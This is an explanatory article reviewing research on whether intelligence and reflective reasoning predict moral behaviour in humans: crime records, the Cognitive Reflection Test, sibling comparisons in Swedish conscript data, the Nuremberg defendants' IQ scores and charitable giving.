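# Does intelligence predict moral behaviour? The evidence on IQ, reflective reasoning and ethics in humans

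## What intelligence, reflective thinking and moral behaviour mean in this research

Researchers in psychology, criminology, economics and philosophy study how intelligence relates to moral behaviour. Their central question is whether people who reason better also behave better, that is, whether they commit fewer crimes, give more to others, cheat less and judge right and wrong more soundly. Philosophers have argued over this since antiquity. Plato's Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly, so wrongdoing always comes from a failure of understanding. In the eighteenth century, David Hume held that reason only finds the means to ends that the passions supply. Philosophers also dispute the more abstract question of whether an agent that made no errors of reasoning would thereby act well.

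Empirical work on the question is much more recent. In *Intelligence and Moral Development*, Fair and Fasko (2025) trace the psychological literature back to a 1941 paper and criticise how researchers in many later studies chose participants and determined intelligence. Part of the difficulty is that researchers have meant several things by intelligence and even more by moral behaviour, so a result for one pair of meanings may not hold for another.

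### General intelligence and IQ

People who do well on a vocabulary test tend to do well at arithmetic, at remembering strings of digits and at completing visual patterns, although these tasks seem to have little in common. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, reported this pattern more than a century ago. Psychologists call it the positive manifold, and they call the ability common to all the tests general intelligence, or g. Researchers can't observe g directly, so they infer it from the correlations between scores on different tests.

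IQ is a test score that estimates g. The test's publisher gives a set of varied tasks to a large sample, compares each person with others of the same age, and scales the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD, a measure of how spread out the scores are) is 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and roughly one in 44 scores above 130. An IQ shows where a person ranks among people of the same age, so a person with an IQ of 120 is not 20% more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100.

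Fluid intelligence is the part of this ability that people use on unfamiliar problems, where learned facts help little. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has built up, such as vocabulary. A common measure of fluid intelligence is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which each item is a grid of abstract figures with one missing. The test-taker has to work out the rule and pick the piece that completes the grid.

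Researchers have long disagreed about whether g is one real capacity or a statistical summary of several, and Fair and Fasko report that the field has no agreed definition of intelligence. They describe a modest solution from the Canadian psychologist Keith Stanovich, which is to use "intelligence" only for the mental abilities that intelligence tests measure, and other words for whatever else good thinking requires. This narrow usage makes it clear what a study measured.

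### How to read a correlation

Most of the evidence on intelligence and conduct is reported as a correlation (r), a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. At 1, both rise together in a perfect straight-line relation. At −1, the relation is also a perfect straight line, but one measure falls as the other rises. At 0, there is no straight-line relation between them.

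Suppose IQ correlates at r = 0.2 with some measure of generosity. Squaring r gives the share of the variance in generosity that IQ accounts for, which here is 0.04, or 4%. Using IQ to predict each person's generosity would make the average squared error only 4% smaller than guessing the population average every time.

The same r can also be used to predict a person's position on one measure from their position on the other. A person with an IQ of 130 is 2 SD above average. Multiplying by 0.2 gives an expected generosity 0.4 SD above average, which is higher than about 66% of the population. This is an average for everyone with that IQ, and their generosity varies almost as much as it does in the whole population (the SD is 98% as large).

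The correlation r can also be expressed as a probability. If both measures follow the normal bell curve, the chance that the person with the higher IQ in a randomly chosen pair is also the more generous is 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. For r = 0.2, that is about 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

| r | Variance accounted for | Expected score of a person 2 SD above average on the other measure | Chance that the higher scorer on one measure is also higher on the other |
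|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.2 SD above average | 53% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.4 SD above average | 56% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.6 SD above average | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.0 SD above average | 67% |

A correlation of 0.2 is still not negligible, because small correlations can produce large differences at the extremes. Suppose a tendency to violence is normally distributed and correlates at −0.2 with IQ. About 10% of people with an IQ of 70 would then be among the most violent 5% of the population, compared with about 2% of people with an IQ of 130. The same correlation can therefore be nearly useless for judging an individual and still matter a good deal when counting rare acts across a whole country.

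*Effect Sizes, Power, and Biases in Intelligence Research* (Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues, 2020) collected 2,442 results from 131 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) and found an average correlation of 0.26. By convention, a correlation of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. This average may well be too high, because the median study had only 60 participants and smaller studies tended to report stronger effects, as one would expect if journals preferred positive findings. With 60 people, an observed correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant by the usual test. If the true correlation is 0.2, roughly two in three studies of that size will fail to detect it, and every study that detects it will overstate it.

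Even a precise correlation does not show why two things go together. A confounder is a third factor that affects both and so can produce a correlation between them. For example, growing up in a poor and dangerous neighbourhood might lower a child's test scores and, separately, raise the child's chance of a conviction. Intelligence and crime would then correlate even if neither influenced the other. Researchers can adjust for confounders they have measured, such as parental income, but not for those they have failed to think of or measured badly. A sibling comparison compares brothers, sisters or twins with each other, which removes the effect of influences they share, including ones nobody recorded. Siblings still differ in friends, illnesses and (unless they are identical twins) genes.

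Measurement error is the gap between a recorded score and the quantity the researcher wanted to measure. Random error makes correlations look weaker than they are. Psychologists express the precision of a measure as its reliability, a number from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). The observed correlation is about equal to the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if the true correlation between intelligence and generosity is 0.2, the IQ test has a reliability of 0.9, and generosity is measured by a single laboratory decision with a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.13.

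Non-random errors are more troublesome because they can push a correlation in either direction. If more intelligent offenders escape arrest more often, a link between low intelligence and convictions will partly reflect who gets caught. Correcting for the reliability of the measures does not remove this bias.

### The algorithmic mind and the reflective mind

A person can have high cognitive ability and not use it on the question at hand. Stanovich built a model of thinking around this observation, which Evans and Stanovich (2013) summarise in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. The model distinguishes two types of mental process. Type 1 processes, such as recognising a face, run automatically once triggered and don't need working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information. Type 2 processes do need working memory, and they allow hypothetical thinking,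 in which a person considers a possibility without confusing it with reality. In this model, Type 1 processes supply a default answer, which stands unless Type 2 thinking intervenes.

Stanovich then splits Type 2 thinking into two levels. The algorithmic mind is the capacity to compute, including the ability to suppress a first answer while working out another. Differences between people at this level are differences in fluid intelligence. The reflective mind is the level of goals and thinking dispositions, such as the habit of collecting information before deciding or of matching the strength of an opinion to the evidence. The reflective mind starts an override of the first answer, and the algorithmic mind carries it out.

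The distinction matters for moral conduct because the model places a person's goals at the reflective level, which IQ tests do not measure. Everyone who takes an IQ test is given the same goal, to find the right answer, so the test does not measure what people pursue when nobody has set them a task. Measures of reflective thinking do not capture this either, since they mostly concern how much people care about truth and evidence. For example, a swindler may plan a fraud patiently and weigh every relevant consideration.

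Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, put the correlation between intelligence and performance on a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. They also report that some faults, including myside bias (the tendency to favour arguments for what one already believes or wants), are almost unrelated to intelligence in university samples. University students vary less in ability than the general population, which lowers correlations, but Stanovich and West hold that the gap between the two levels remains substantial after correction for this.

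Several psychologists dispute the model, denying that there are two distinct types of process at all. Woods (2012), a philosopher who reviewed Stanovich's book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, accepted much of the picture but thought the border between the levels was partly an artefact of testing, because Stanovich assigns any function that IQ tests measure to the algorithmic mind. Stanovich therefore places starting an override and sustaining it at different levels, although sustaining an effort may amount to repeatedly deciding to continue. Woods also saw a possible regress. If it takes deliberate reflection to start reflecting, something must first start that reflection, and if reflection starts automatically, the reflective person is to that extent relying on habit. These objections concern how the mind is organised, not the more ordinary observation that ability differs from the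 inclination to use it, and a study can still try to measure the two separately.

Reflection also doesn't guarantee a good answer. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to blame every error on intuition and credit every correct response to deliberation. Intuition works well when experience has trained it on useful cues and no one, such as a supermarket or advertiser, is manipulating them. Reflection doesn't guarantee good conduct either, since a person may reflect and find a reason to walk past a stranger whom someone else would have helped instinctively.

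### The Cognitive Reflection Test

People can rate how carefully they think on a questionnaire, but careless thinkers may not know that they are careless. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which measures performance instead. Each of its three questions has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out how much the ball costs.

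The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think at once of 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1.00 and the two together cost 2b + 1.00. Setting this equal to 1.10 gives b = 0.05. The algebra is easy for most adults, and the test depends on that because, according to the theory, people who get it wrong have usually not checked their answer.

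Frederick described the test as a measure of the "ability or disposition to reflect", and the ambiguity of that "or" has caused problems since. In student samples, CRT scores typically correlate at 0.40 to 0.45 with tests of general ability. They correlate even more strongly with numeracy, or skill with numbers. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, compared two explanations of CRT scores. Under the "Cognitive Reflection Hypothesis", scores reflect the ability to detect and correct a wrong intuition, while under the "Numeracy Hypothesis", they mainly reflect skill with numbers. Sinayev and Peters separated the two skills statistically and concluded that the CRT measures calculation more than reflection. In their first study, the reflective component did not improve predictions of people's decisions once they had accounted for numerical skill.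 They also noted that even checking the answer "10 cents" takes arithmetic. Pennycook and Ross (2016) published a commentary on this work.

The best study so far of whether the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) measures something other than mathematical ability was a joint one by researchers who disagreed on the question. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) gave 4,407 people an eight-item version of the CRT and eight ordinary mathematics questions of similar difficulty that had no tempting wrong answer. In one CRT item, a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. When asked the price of the hammer, 26% gave the right answer, $15, and 67% answered $30. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.75, and at an estimated 0.88 after correction for measurement error, so the CRT is to a large extent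 a mathematics test.

The CRT was nonetheless better than the mathematics questions at predicting beliefs about religion and the paranormal, choices about delay and risk, and answers to trick questions that needed no mathematics. The mathematics questions were better only at predicting performance on a separate test of numeracy. Meyer and colleagues then told people which CRT items they had missed and let them try again, and the average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight. These second scores, which no longer depended on people noticing their own mistakes, behaved more like scores on a mathematics test. People corrected fewer than a quarter of their errors, which suggests that a low score often reflects difficulty with the problem as well as haste, though some people may not have bothered the second time. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest claims depend heavily on the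 statistical correction for measurement error.

That correction matters for the CRT in general, because a test of three questions is noisy. Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2021), in *Criterion Validity of Cognitive Reflection for Predicting Job Performance and Training Proficiency*, pooled seven studies of cognitive reflection and performance at work and found an average observed correlation of 0.28. Correcting for the average reliability of the reflection tests (0.69) and the performance measures (0.88) raised the estimate to 0.36.

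It is also unclear how the test relates to character. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* found no correlation between cognitive reflection and questionnaire scores for diligence, perfectionism or prudence, traits one would expect in people who check their work. A correlation between CRT scores and honest or generous conduct could come from reflection, intelligence or skill with numbers, and researchers cannot tell which unless they also measure intelligence and numerical skill.

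### Four outcomes and the morality behind them

Moral behaviour is harder to define. Fair and Fasko note that some psychologists of moral development have emphasised reasoning, others behaviour and others feeling. Studies of intelligence and conduct mostly record one of four outcomes.

Moral behaviour in this research includes avoiding harm, helping others and being honest. Researchers usually measure harm avoidance from criminal records or people's own reports of violence and theft. Helping includes donating, volunteering and sharing. Psychologists call this prosocial behaviour, which means action that benefits others at some cost to the person acting, whatever the motive. To test honesty, researchers typically pay people according to the result they report for a die roll that only they can see, then compare the reported rolls with what chance would produce. Moral judgement is what a person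 says is right or wrong, as distinct from what they do, and researchers measure it with interviews, questionnaires and invented dilemmas.

A person can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. A generous donor may cheat on taxes, and someone who has never hurt anybody may never have helped anybody. Intelligence might also affect each outcome for reasons that have little to do with moral concern. An intelligent person may stay out of prison because a good salary leaves little reason to steal, give more because they have more money, and score well on a test of moral judgement because they can follow its difficult prose. Intelligence may also make it easier to construct a lie. A correlation between intelligence and one outcome is therefore weak evidence about the others.

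None of the four is morality itself, either. In the United States after 1850, federal law made it a crime to hide a person who had escaped from slavery. Someone who hid a fugitive and lied to the marshals would count as an offender in court records and as a liar in a test of honesty, but most people now would say that this person acted better than a law-abiding neighbour who informed. People can also help a bad cause, or help because they want to be admired. And someone may judge every case correctly but never act on those judgements.

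Both adopting these measures and criticising them for missing something rely on a moral standard. Fair and Fasko cite a definition of morality as "prescriptive norms regarding how individuals ought to treat one another", which doesn't specify the norms or whether they cover animals. A researcher who counts convictions has to decide whether cannabis possession belongs in the same total as assault. Counting coins given to a stranger assumes that giving more is better, even when the giver is poor and has children to feed. Anyone who wants a single score for moral behaviour has to decide, without any measurement to settle it, how much weight to give a lie relative to a donation.

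How much this matters depends on the outcome a study measures. Fair and Fasko report that, in studies across several cultures and ages, people regard rules about fairness and the welfare of others as binding regardless of what an authority or a majority decides. This agreement does not prove the rules correct, but few readers will dispute a study's premise that unprovoked assault is wrong. The premises of studies of moral judgement are more open to dispute. If people with high CRT scores are more willing to sacrifice one person to save five, that does not show that they judge better, because philosophers have not settled whether the sacrifice is right.

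## Crime records and intelligence test scores

Early in the twentieth century, many criminologists assumed that criminals were unintelligent. *Intelligence and Crime*, Wright's encyclopedia survey of the field, cites fifty studies from 1910 to 1914 that classed an average of 51% of delinquents in institutions as "feebleminded". In 1931 the American criminologist Edwin Sutherland compared adult offenders with army draftees and found almost no difference in their scores. Most criminologists then lost interest in the subject until the 1970s. Interest returned in 1977, when Travis Hirschi and Michael Hindelang reviewed half a dozen well-known studies and concluded that IQ predicted delinquency at least as well as social class did.

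Studies usually estimate the correlation between IQ and offending at about r = −0.20, with offenders averaging 8 to 10 IQ points below non-offenders. Wright describes several studies with similar results. Researchers matched the army test scores of 4,552 Danish men to police records and found a correlation of −0.19. *Explaining the relation between IQ and delinquency* (Lynam, Moffitt and Stouthamer-Loeber, 1993) found a correlation of −0.22 among Pittsburgh boys of about 13 who reported their own offences. The link was much stronger for verbal ability (−0.33) than for non-verbal ability (−0.06). It also held after the researchers adjusted for race, class and how hard the boys seemed to be trying on the test.

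Crime might also lower IQ, through head injuries, drug use or missed schooling. This can't be the whole explanation, because IQ measured before children are old enough to commit crimes also predicts crime. In a Swedish study that followed 122 males, IQ at age three correlated at −0.25 with the number of crimes on their records by age thirty.

Researchers disagree about whether the correlation of −0.20 between IQ and crime is large. Wright cites two sociologists who called it negligible and others who treated low IQ as close to the root of the crime problem. He takes a middle position by comparing IQ with other predictors. In one study of young people, having delinquent friends correlated with crime at 0.40 and having a full-time job at −0.13. In *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, the psychologist Stewart-Williams ranks intelligence "head and shoulders above" poverty, peers and personality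 as a predictor of crime, but Wright's figure for delinquent friends is twice as large as the one for IQ.

### Violent convictions among Swedish conscripts

Most of these samples were small or came from a single city. Sweden has much better data, because until 2007 the army tested nearly every man at about 18, and a national register holds every conviction in the lower courts since 1973. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) linked the test scores to the convictions for 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. The study counted convictions up to 2009 for homicide, assault, robbery, threats, arson and similar offences, but left out sexual crimes because these may have different causes. The army scored ability on a nine-point scale with a mean of 5 and an SD of 2, so two points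 equal 15 points of IQ.

Frisell and colleagues ran their main analysis on pairs of brothers, including 119,195 pairs of full brothers who grew up together. Of these men, 6.6% had at least one violent conviction. The convicted men averaged 3.9 on the ability scale, against 5.2 for the others, a gap of 0.72 SD or about 11 IQ points. Frisell and colleagues write in their conclusion that the gap exceeds one SD, but in their results it ranges from 0.58 to 0.72 across the different groups of brothers. In the full- and half-brother samples combined, men convicted of assault averaged 3.8 and men convicted of homicide averaged 3.6.

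The gap in the largest study converts to a correlation of about −0.18, very near the older estimate of −0.20. The formula r = d√(p(1 − p)) / √(1 + d²p(1 − p)) gives the size of the correlation, where d is the gap in SDs (0.72) and p is the share of men with a conviction (0.066). The sign is negative because convictions go with lower scores. This correlation is calculated from the published figures and does not appear in the paper.

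The size of the correlation is also limited because few men have a conviction. With only 6.6% convicted, r could not go beyond about −0.52 even if the convicted men were exactly the 6.6% with the lowest scores. The observed −0.18 is therefore stronger than it looks, at about a third of the maximum possible.

Frisell and colleagues used probit regression to estimate how risk changes with ability. This method assumes that men's underlying tendency towards violent crime follows a bell curve, and that a man is convicted if his tendency passes a threshold. The coefficient is the change in that tendency, in SDs, for each extra point on the ability scale. It was −0.19 among the full brothers when they were analysed as if they were unrelated. Adjusting for family income, growing up with a single mother and the size of the home town changed it only to −0.18.

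### Comparing brothers

This adjustment misses many differences between families. Two families with the same income in the same town can differ in how much the parents drink or hit their children, and the census recorded neither. Frisell and colleagues therefore compared each man with his brother. If differences between families explained the whole association, the lower-scoring brother would be no more likely to have a conviction than the higher-scoring one. If the association were as strong between brothers as between unrelated men, differences between families could not easily explain it.

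Researchers had made smaller comparisons within families before. A study from 1936 compared 105 delinquents with their law-abiding siblings, and a later one used 411 thirteen-year-old twins in London. Neither found a statistically significant link, though samples of this size could easily have missed one.

In Sweden, the link between intelligence scores and crime was weaker within families but still clear. When Frisell and colleagues compared full brothers, the coefficient shrank from −0.19 to −0.10. It shrank less for half-brothers raised together (−0.18 to −0.13) and least for those raised apart (−0.18 to −0.16).

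Probit coefficients are easier to understand when converted into risks. Suppose a man of average ability has a 5.5% chance of a violent conviction, which puts him 1.60 SD below the threshold. A man one SD lower in ability scores two points lower on the scale. Using the unpaired coefficient, he is 2 × 0.19 = 0.38 SD closer to the threshold, and his risk is the share of a normal curve beyond the remaining 1.22 SD, about 11%. Using the brother coefficient, he is only 0.20 SD closer, and his risk is about 8%. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

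| IQ equivalent | Risk on the unpaired coefficient (−0.19) | Risk on the brother coefficient (−0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20% | 12% |
| 85 | 11% | 8% |
| 100 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 115 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| 130 | 0.9% | 2.3% |

The top and bottom rows are probably a little too high, since Frisell and colleagues found that their model slightly overestimated convictions at both ends of the scale. Even on the steeper estimate, about nine in ten men with an IQ of 85 are never convicted of a violent crime.

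### Why measurement error exaggerates the fall

Measurement error in a test matters more when brothers are compared, so the drop from −0.19 to −0.10 doesn't prove that family background explains nearly half of the link.

Suppose the army's test had a reliability of 0.9. Out of every 100 units of variance in the scores, 90 then reflect real differences between men and 10 are noise. The scores of full brothers correlated at 0.49, so brothers share 49 of the 100 units. They do not share the noise, because a headache on one brother's test day does not affect the other's score. Comparing brothers therefore removes 49 units and leaves 51, of which 10 are still noise. Noise now makes up about 20% of the variance instead of 10%, which weakens the observed link further.

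If λ is the reliability of the test and ρ is the correlation between brothers' scores, then without confounding the brother coefficient should equal the unpaired one multiplied by (λ − ρ) / (λ(1 − ρ)). This gives −0.17 for a reliability of 0.9 and −0.14 for a reliability of 0.8, which match the expected values that Frisell and colleagues published. They observed a coefficient of −0.10, which noise alone would produce only if the reliability were between 0.6 and 0.7.

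Frisell and colleagues thought this unlikely. They found no published reliability figure for the test, but when men retook its predecessor after one to four years, their scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.89 with their first ones. Latvala, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2016), in *Paternal antisocial behavior and sons' cognitive ability*, cite internal consistency figures of 0.79 to 0.91 for the test these conscripts took.

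Correcting both coefficients for noise gives a fairer comparison. With a reliability of 0.9, the unpaired coefficient becomes about −0.21 and the brother coefficient about −0.12. With a reliability of 0.8, they become about −0.24 and −0.16. Roughly 60% to 70% of the association therefore remains when brothers are compared, up from 53% before correction. Frisell and colleagues accordingly concluded that factors shared by brothers explain part of the link between intelligence and violent crime, but that most of it remains.

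The remaining association need not be an effect of intelligence. A comparison of brothers uses information only from pairs whose scores differ, and something must have caused the difference. Frisell and colleagues explain that the method reduces confounding only from factors on which brothers are more alike than they are in intelligence. It has no effect on confounding from factors on which they are about as alike, and it can worsen confounding from factors on which they are less alike.

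Impulsivity is an obvious factor that could still distort the comparison between brothers. An impulsive boy may do badly on tests and also hit people, even if his test performance has nothing to do with the violence. Impulsivity is about as heritable as intelligence, so brothers are probably about as similar in it, and comparing them would then leave its influence unchanged. The factors that the comparison did remove must have been ones that brothers largely share when they grow up together. Frisell and colleagues suggest parenting, including neglect and abuse.

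### Shared genes and convicted parents

Latvala and colleagues used the Swedish registers to look for a genetic contribution to the link between crime and test scores. They compared the scores of 1,177,173 men according to their fathers' criminal records. Sons of men with any conviction scored 0.28 SD lower than other men's sons, and sons of violent offenders scored 0.49 SD lower. A father's crimes might lower his son's score by disrupting the home, or father and son might share genes that affect both crime and test scores.

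To separate these explanations, Latvala and colleagues compared cousins whose fathers were siblings, where one father had a conviction and the other did not. In the general population, sons of convicted fathers scored 0.53 points lower on the nine-point scale. The gap shrank to 0.38 points when the fathers were half-siblings and 0.22 when they were full siblings. When the fathers were identical twins, the sons of the convicted twin scored 0.14 points higher, but with only 674 pairs this difference was not statistically significant. In a statistical model of the same families, genes accounted for 82% of the link between fathers' crimes and sons' scores, and surroundings shared by the extended family accounted for the rest.

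Each extra point of ability in a father was also associated with 13% lower odds of a conviction in his son. This association, too, was weaker when the fathers being compared were more closely related.

The 82% applies to a link between two generations, not to the link between a man's own intelligence and his own crimes. It also doesn't show how the genes work. Some genes might affect intelligence and aggression separately, in which case raising someone's intelligence would not change their conduct. Or they might affect intelligence, which then affects conduct. Either mechanism would produce the pattern that Latvala and colleagues found.

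Higher intelligence predicts fewer convictions even among men whose family background puts them at higher risk. Researchers followed 495,109 Swedish men with at least one convicted parent. At any given age, men in the top ability group were 0.18 to 0.40 times as likely to receive a first conviction as those in the bottom group, depending on the type of crime. Most of the gap remained when the researchers compared brothers. They found the same pattern among 847,677 men without a convicted parent, so high ability does not seem to protect the sons of offenders more than other men.

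### How low ability might lead to crime

If intelligence does affect crime, how it does so matters for the question of moral behaviour. The criminologists who wrote about "feebleminded" offenders thought that such people could not tell right from wrong. Wright reports that this view lost favour as it became clear that few criminals have an intellectual disability and that most recognise the rules they break. Ignorance of right and wrong is therefore a poor explanation for the correlation.

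According to Wright, the most widely accepted explanation for the link between low IQ and crime is that children who find lessons hard do badly, become frustrated and lose their attachment to school, and with it a reason to stay out of trouble. On this account, a low score leads to crime because of how schools reward ability, so two equally decent children could end up with very different criminal records. Many studies support this explanation by showing that the link shrinks after adjustment for school performance, but Frisell and colleagues caution that this adjustment introduces bias if other factors influence both school performance and crime. Low IQ is also associated with behaviour problems before children start school.

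Another explanation is that parents teach children to behave largely by talking to them, so a child who has trouble following what they say may learn less. This would fit the especially strong correlation with verbal ability in Pittsburgh. It is also the only explanation here in which intelligence helps people learn moral rules rather than avoid trouble.

### Whether the pattern holds at the extremes

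In *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015) compared the verbal, mathematical and spatial scores of Finnish men born in 1987 with nine measures of offending from official records. Offending fell steadily as scores rose over most of the range, with some signs that the relationship departed from a straight line at the very lowest and very highest scores.

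Two American analyses found a more curved relationship between IQ and antisocial behaviour. Mears and Cochran (2013), in *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?*, used a national survey of young people and matched participants on background characteristics. They found less offending at both low and high IQs than in the middle, but warned that differences in social class may bias the results of such methods. Matching compares people with similar backgrounds but different scores, and there may be too few poor children with very high scores, or rich children with very low ones. Silver (2019), in *Linear and non-linear*, fitted sixty statistical models to data from another American survey and found straight lines in some and curves in others, depending on the measure of antisocial behaviour and on the participants' age, sex and race.

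The Scandinavian samples are the better evidence for most of the ability range because they cover nearly whole generations of men. In the Swedish data, the rate of violent convictions rose with each step down the ability scale. These data are weaker at the very bottom because the army exempted many men with intellectual disabilities. People with very low ability may well offend less than a straight-line trend predicts, perhaps because other people supervise them more closely.

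### Whether intelligent offenders escape conviction

Intelligent offenders may get caught less often, an idea criminologists call the differential detection hypothesis. Frisell and colleagues accept that this probably explains some of their result. They suggest that violent men with lower intelligence may be easier to identify, less deceptive and worse at handling interrogation and trial.

*The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) used a large American survey and found that people with higher verbal scores were more likely to avoid arrest for their crimes.

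But detection rates would have to differ greatly to explain the whole link. Under the unpaired estimate in the table, 11% of men with an IQ of 85 and 2.4% of men with an IQ of 115 are convicted of a violent crime. If violent men were equally common in both groups, those with the lower IQ would have to be more than four times as likely as the others to ever be convicted. A difference that large is hard to believe for crimes such as assault, where the victim has often seen the attacker.

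Self-reports offer a better test because they include crimes the police never heard about. Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, divided 13-year-olds in New Zealand into those with a police record for delinquency, those who were delinquent but had no record, and those who were not delinquent. The two delinquent groups did not differ significantly in IQ, and both scored lower than the non-delinquent group. If only the less intelligent delinquents were caught, those without a record should have scored higher than those with one.

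Wright reports that IQ generally correlates somewhat more weakly with self-reported crime than with officially recorded crime. Among 257 high school students in San Diego, the correlation was −0.16 for serious offences such as robbery and car theft, and −0.08 for minor ones such as petty theft and truancy. Differences in who gets caught therefore probably strengthen the correlation in court records but do not fully explain it. However, intelligent offenders may also be quicker to see the risk of admitting a crime on a form, which would bias self-reports.

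### High-IQ offenders and white-collar crime

Most research on crime barely covers people with very high IQs. In *Criminal Genius* (2016), J. C. Oleson, a criminologist at the University of Auckland, reports asking 465 people with IQs of at least 130 and 756 controls about 72 offences, from abusing work privileges to homicide. The high-IQ group came from an exclusive high-IQ society, elite universities and prisons in the United States and Britain. Their average IQ was 148.7, compared with 115.4 for the controls.

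The high-IQ group reported higher rates for 50 of the 72 offences. *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) found that, for violent offences, this group reported more arrests than the controls but fewer convictions. This gives some support to the idea that intelligence helps people in court.

The study is weak evidence that very intelligent people commit more crime. Oleson included prisoners in the high-IQ group but not among the controls, who were students on a distance-learning course. People who join a high-IQ society may also differ from others with the same scores. Some of the IQs were estimated from participants' reports of their scores or from their education and occupation. One person Oleson interviewed claimed responsibility for more than a dozen unsolved murders, and in a group of this size a single such claim, true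 or false, could produce a difference between the groups in the average number of crimes per person. The controls' IQs were also an SD above average, so the study provides little evidence about how intelligent people compare with everyone else.

According to Quartz's *Why do highly intelligent people commit crimes*, Schwartz also found slightly raised offending in the highest IQ group, but stressed that it was still "much, much lower" than among people with very low scores.

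Some participants told Oleson in interviews that ordinary people should follow conventional rules but that they didn't have to. Many offenders regarded their own moral analyses as "legitimate, possibly superior, alternatives to obedience to conventional social norms and laws". Some of them may have been right about particular laws. Still, the interviews show that people can use considerable reasoning ability to argue that they are exempt from rules they think everyone else should follow.

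White-collar crime is the type most likely to be an exception to the usual pattern. Embezzlers need access to accounts and insider traders need inside information, and both usually come with jobs that favour people who do well on tests. In Oleson's data, the share of people who admitted to any white-collar offence rose slightly with IQ. But the category includes copying copyrighted material and forging a signature as well as manipulating financial accounts, so these figures can't establish that intelligent people commit more financial crime. They suggest that a correlation based on assault and robbery may not extend to crimes that require a good job.

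### The Nuremberg defendants

The best-known example of intelligent people behaving immorally comes from the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders. Gustave Gilbert, an American army psychologist at the prison, gave an IQ test to 21 of the defendants and published the scores in his *Nuremberg Diary* in 1947. They averaged 128, higher than about 97% of the population. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, scored 138. Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper, had the lowest score, 106. The tribunal acquitted three of the 21, including the top scorer, the banker Hjalmar Schacht (143), but the eighteen it convicted averaged 127.

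These scores show that highly intelligent people can take part in mass murder, but not how common such people are. The defendants were ministers, admirals, generals and senior officials, and people who reach such positions tend to score well in any country. The Allies also chose whom to try by rank, so the group leaves out the much larger number of ordinary men who did the shooting. Nobody collected scores from Germans in similar positions who refused to take part, so the Nuremberg scores cannot show whether intelligence made participation more or less likely. A correlation of −0.20 in the general population is compatible with a group of 21 very intelligent men who did terrible things.

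### What lawbreaking tells us about morality

Criminal records leave out harm that the law permits or the state commits. No German court before 1945 would have convicted the defendants for carrying out their own government's policies, so a study like the Swedish one, carried out in Germany in 1940, would have counted most of them as law-abiding. If intelligent people are more likely to hold positions that allow them to do such harm, their clean records will make them look more moral than they are.

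In a country like modern Sweden, a conviction for violence is a reasonable sign of serious wrongdoing. The evidence therefore supports a modest association between higher intelligence and less violent wrongdoing, at least among men. It is much less informative about whether the more intelligent men were less violent because of concern for others, self-control or the foresight to avoid prison.

Studying crimes with little risk of punishment could help to separate these motives. If intelligence reduces crime mainly by making people care more about others, intelligent people should also commit fewer harmful acts that they could easily get away with. If it works mainly through foresight, the difference in offending should shrink or disappear when the risk is low. Oleson's white-collar figures fit the foresight explanation somewhat better, but intelligent people also have more opportunities for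 such crimes, and a fair test would have to give everyone the same opportunity.

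## Records of charitable giving and voting

Records of charitable giving avoid one of the main difficulties with criminal records. People aren't punished for failing to give, so if more intelligent people give more, fear of punishment can't be the reason. Until recently, most evidence on giving came from surveys, in which people may exaggerate their generosity, or from laboratory games played for small sums, which produced conflicting results. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) instead linked the army test scores of 1.2 million Swedes to government records of their donations, voting and cars.

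### What the registers recorded

The scores come from the same conscription tests used in the Swedish study of violent crime, and many of the same men appear in both studies. Elinder and Erixson describe the data in detail in a 2023 working paper with the same title. The men were born between 1951 and 1979. Higher scores led to more attractive posts during compulsory service, so most of the men had a reason to try. They were on average in their late 40s or early 50s when the registers recorded their behaviour.

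A man counted as a donor if he made at least one gift of 200 kronor (about $20) or more to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015. The state gave tax reductions for larger donations in those years, and the charities reported the gifts to the tax agency, so a donor only had to supply his personal identity number. In the United States, by contrast, donors have to claim the deduction on a tax form, so intelligent people could look more generous in tax records simply because they are better at filling in forms.

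Elinder and Erixson measured voting with the electoral rolls for the 2009 European Parliament election, in which 45.5% of the electorate voted. The rolls show who voted, whereas people in surveys often claim to have voted when they did not. The third measure was whether anyone in the man's household owned a car that ran on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity between 2007 and 2015. Such cars usually cost more than similar conventional ones, and other people share the benefit of their lower emissions.

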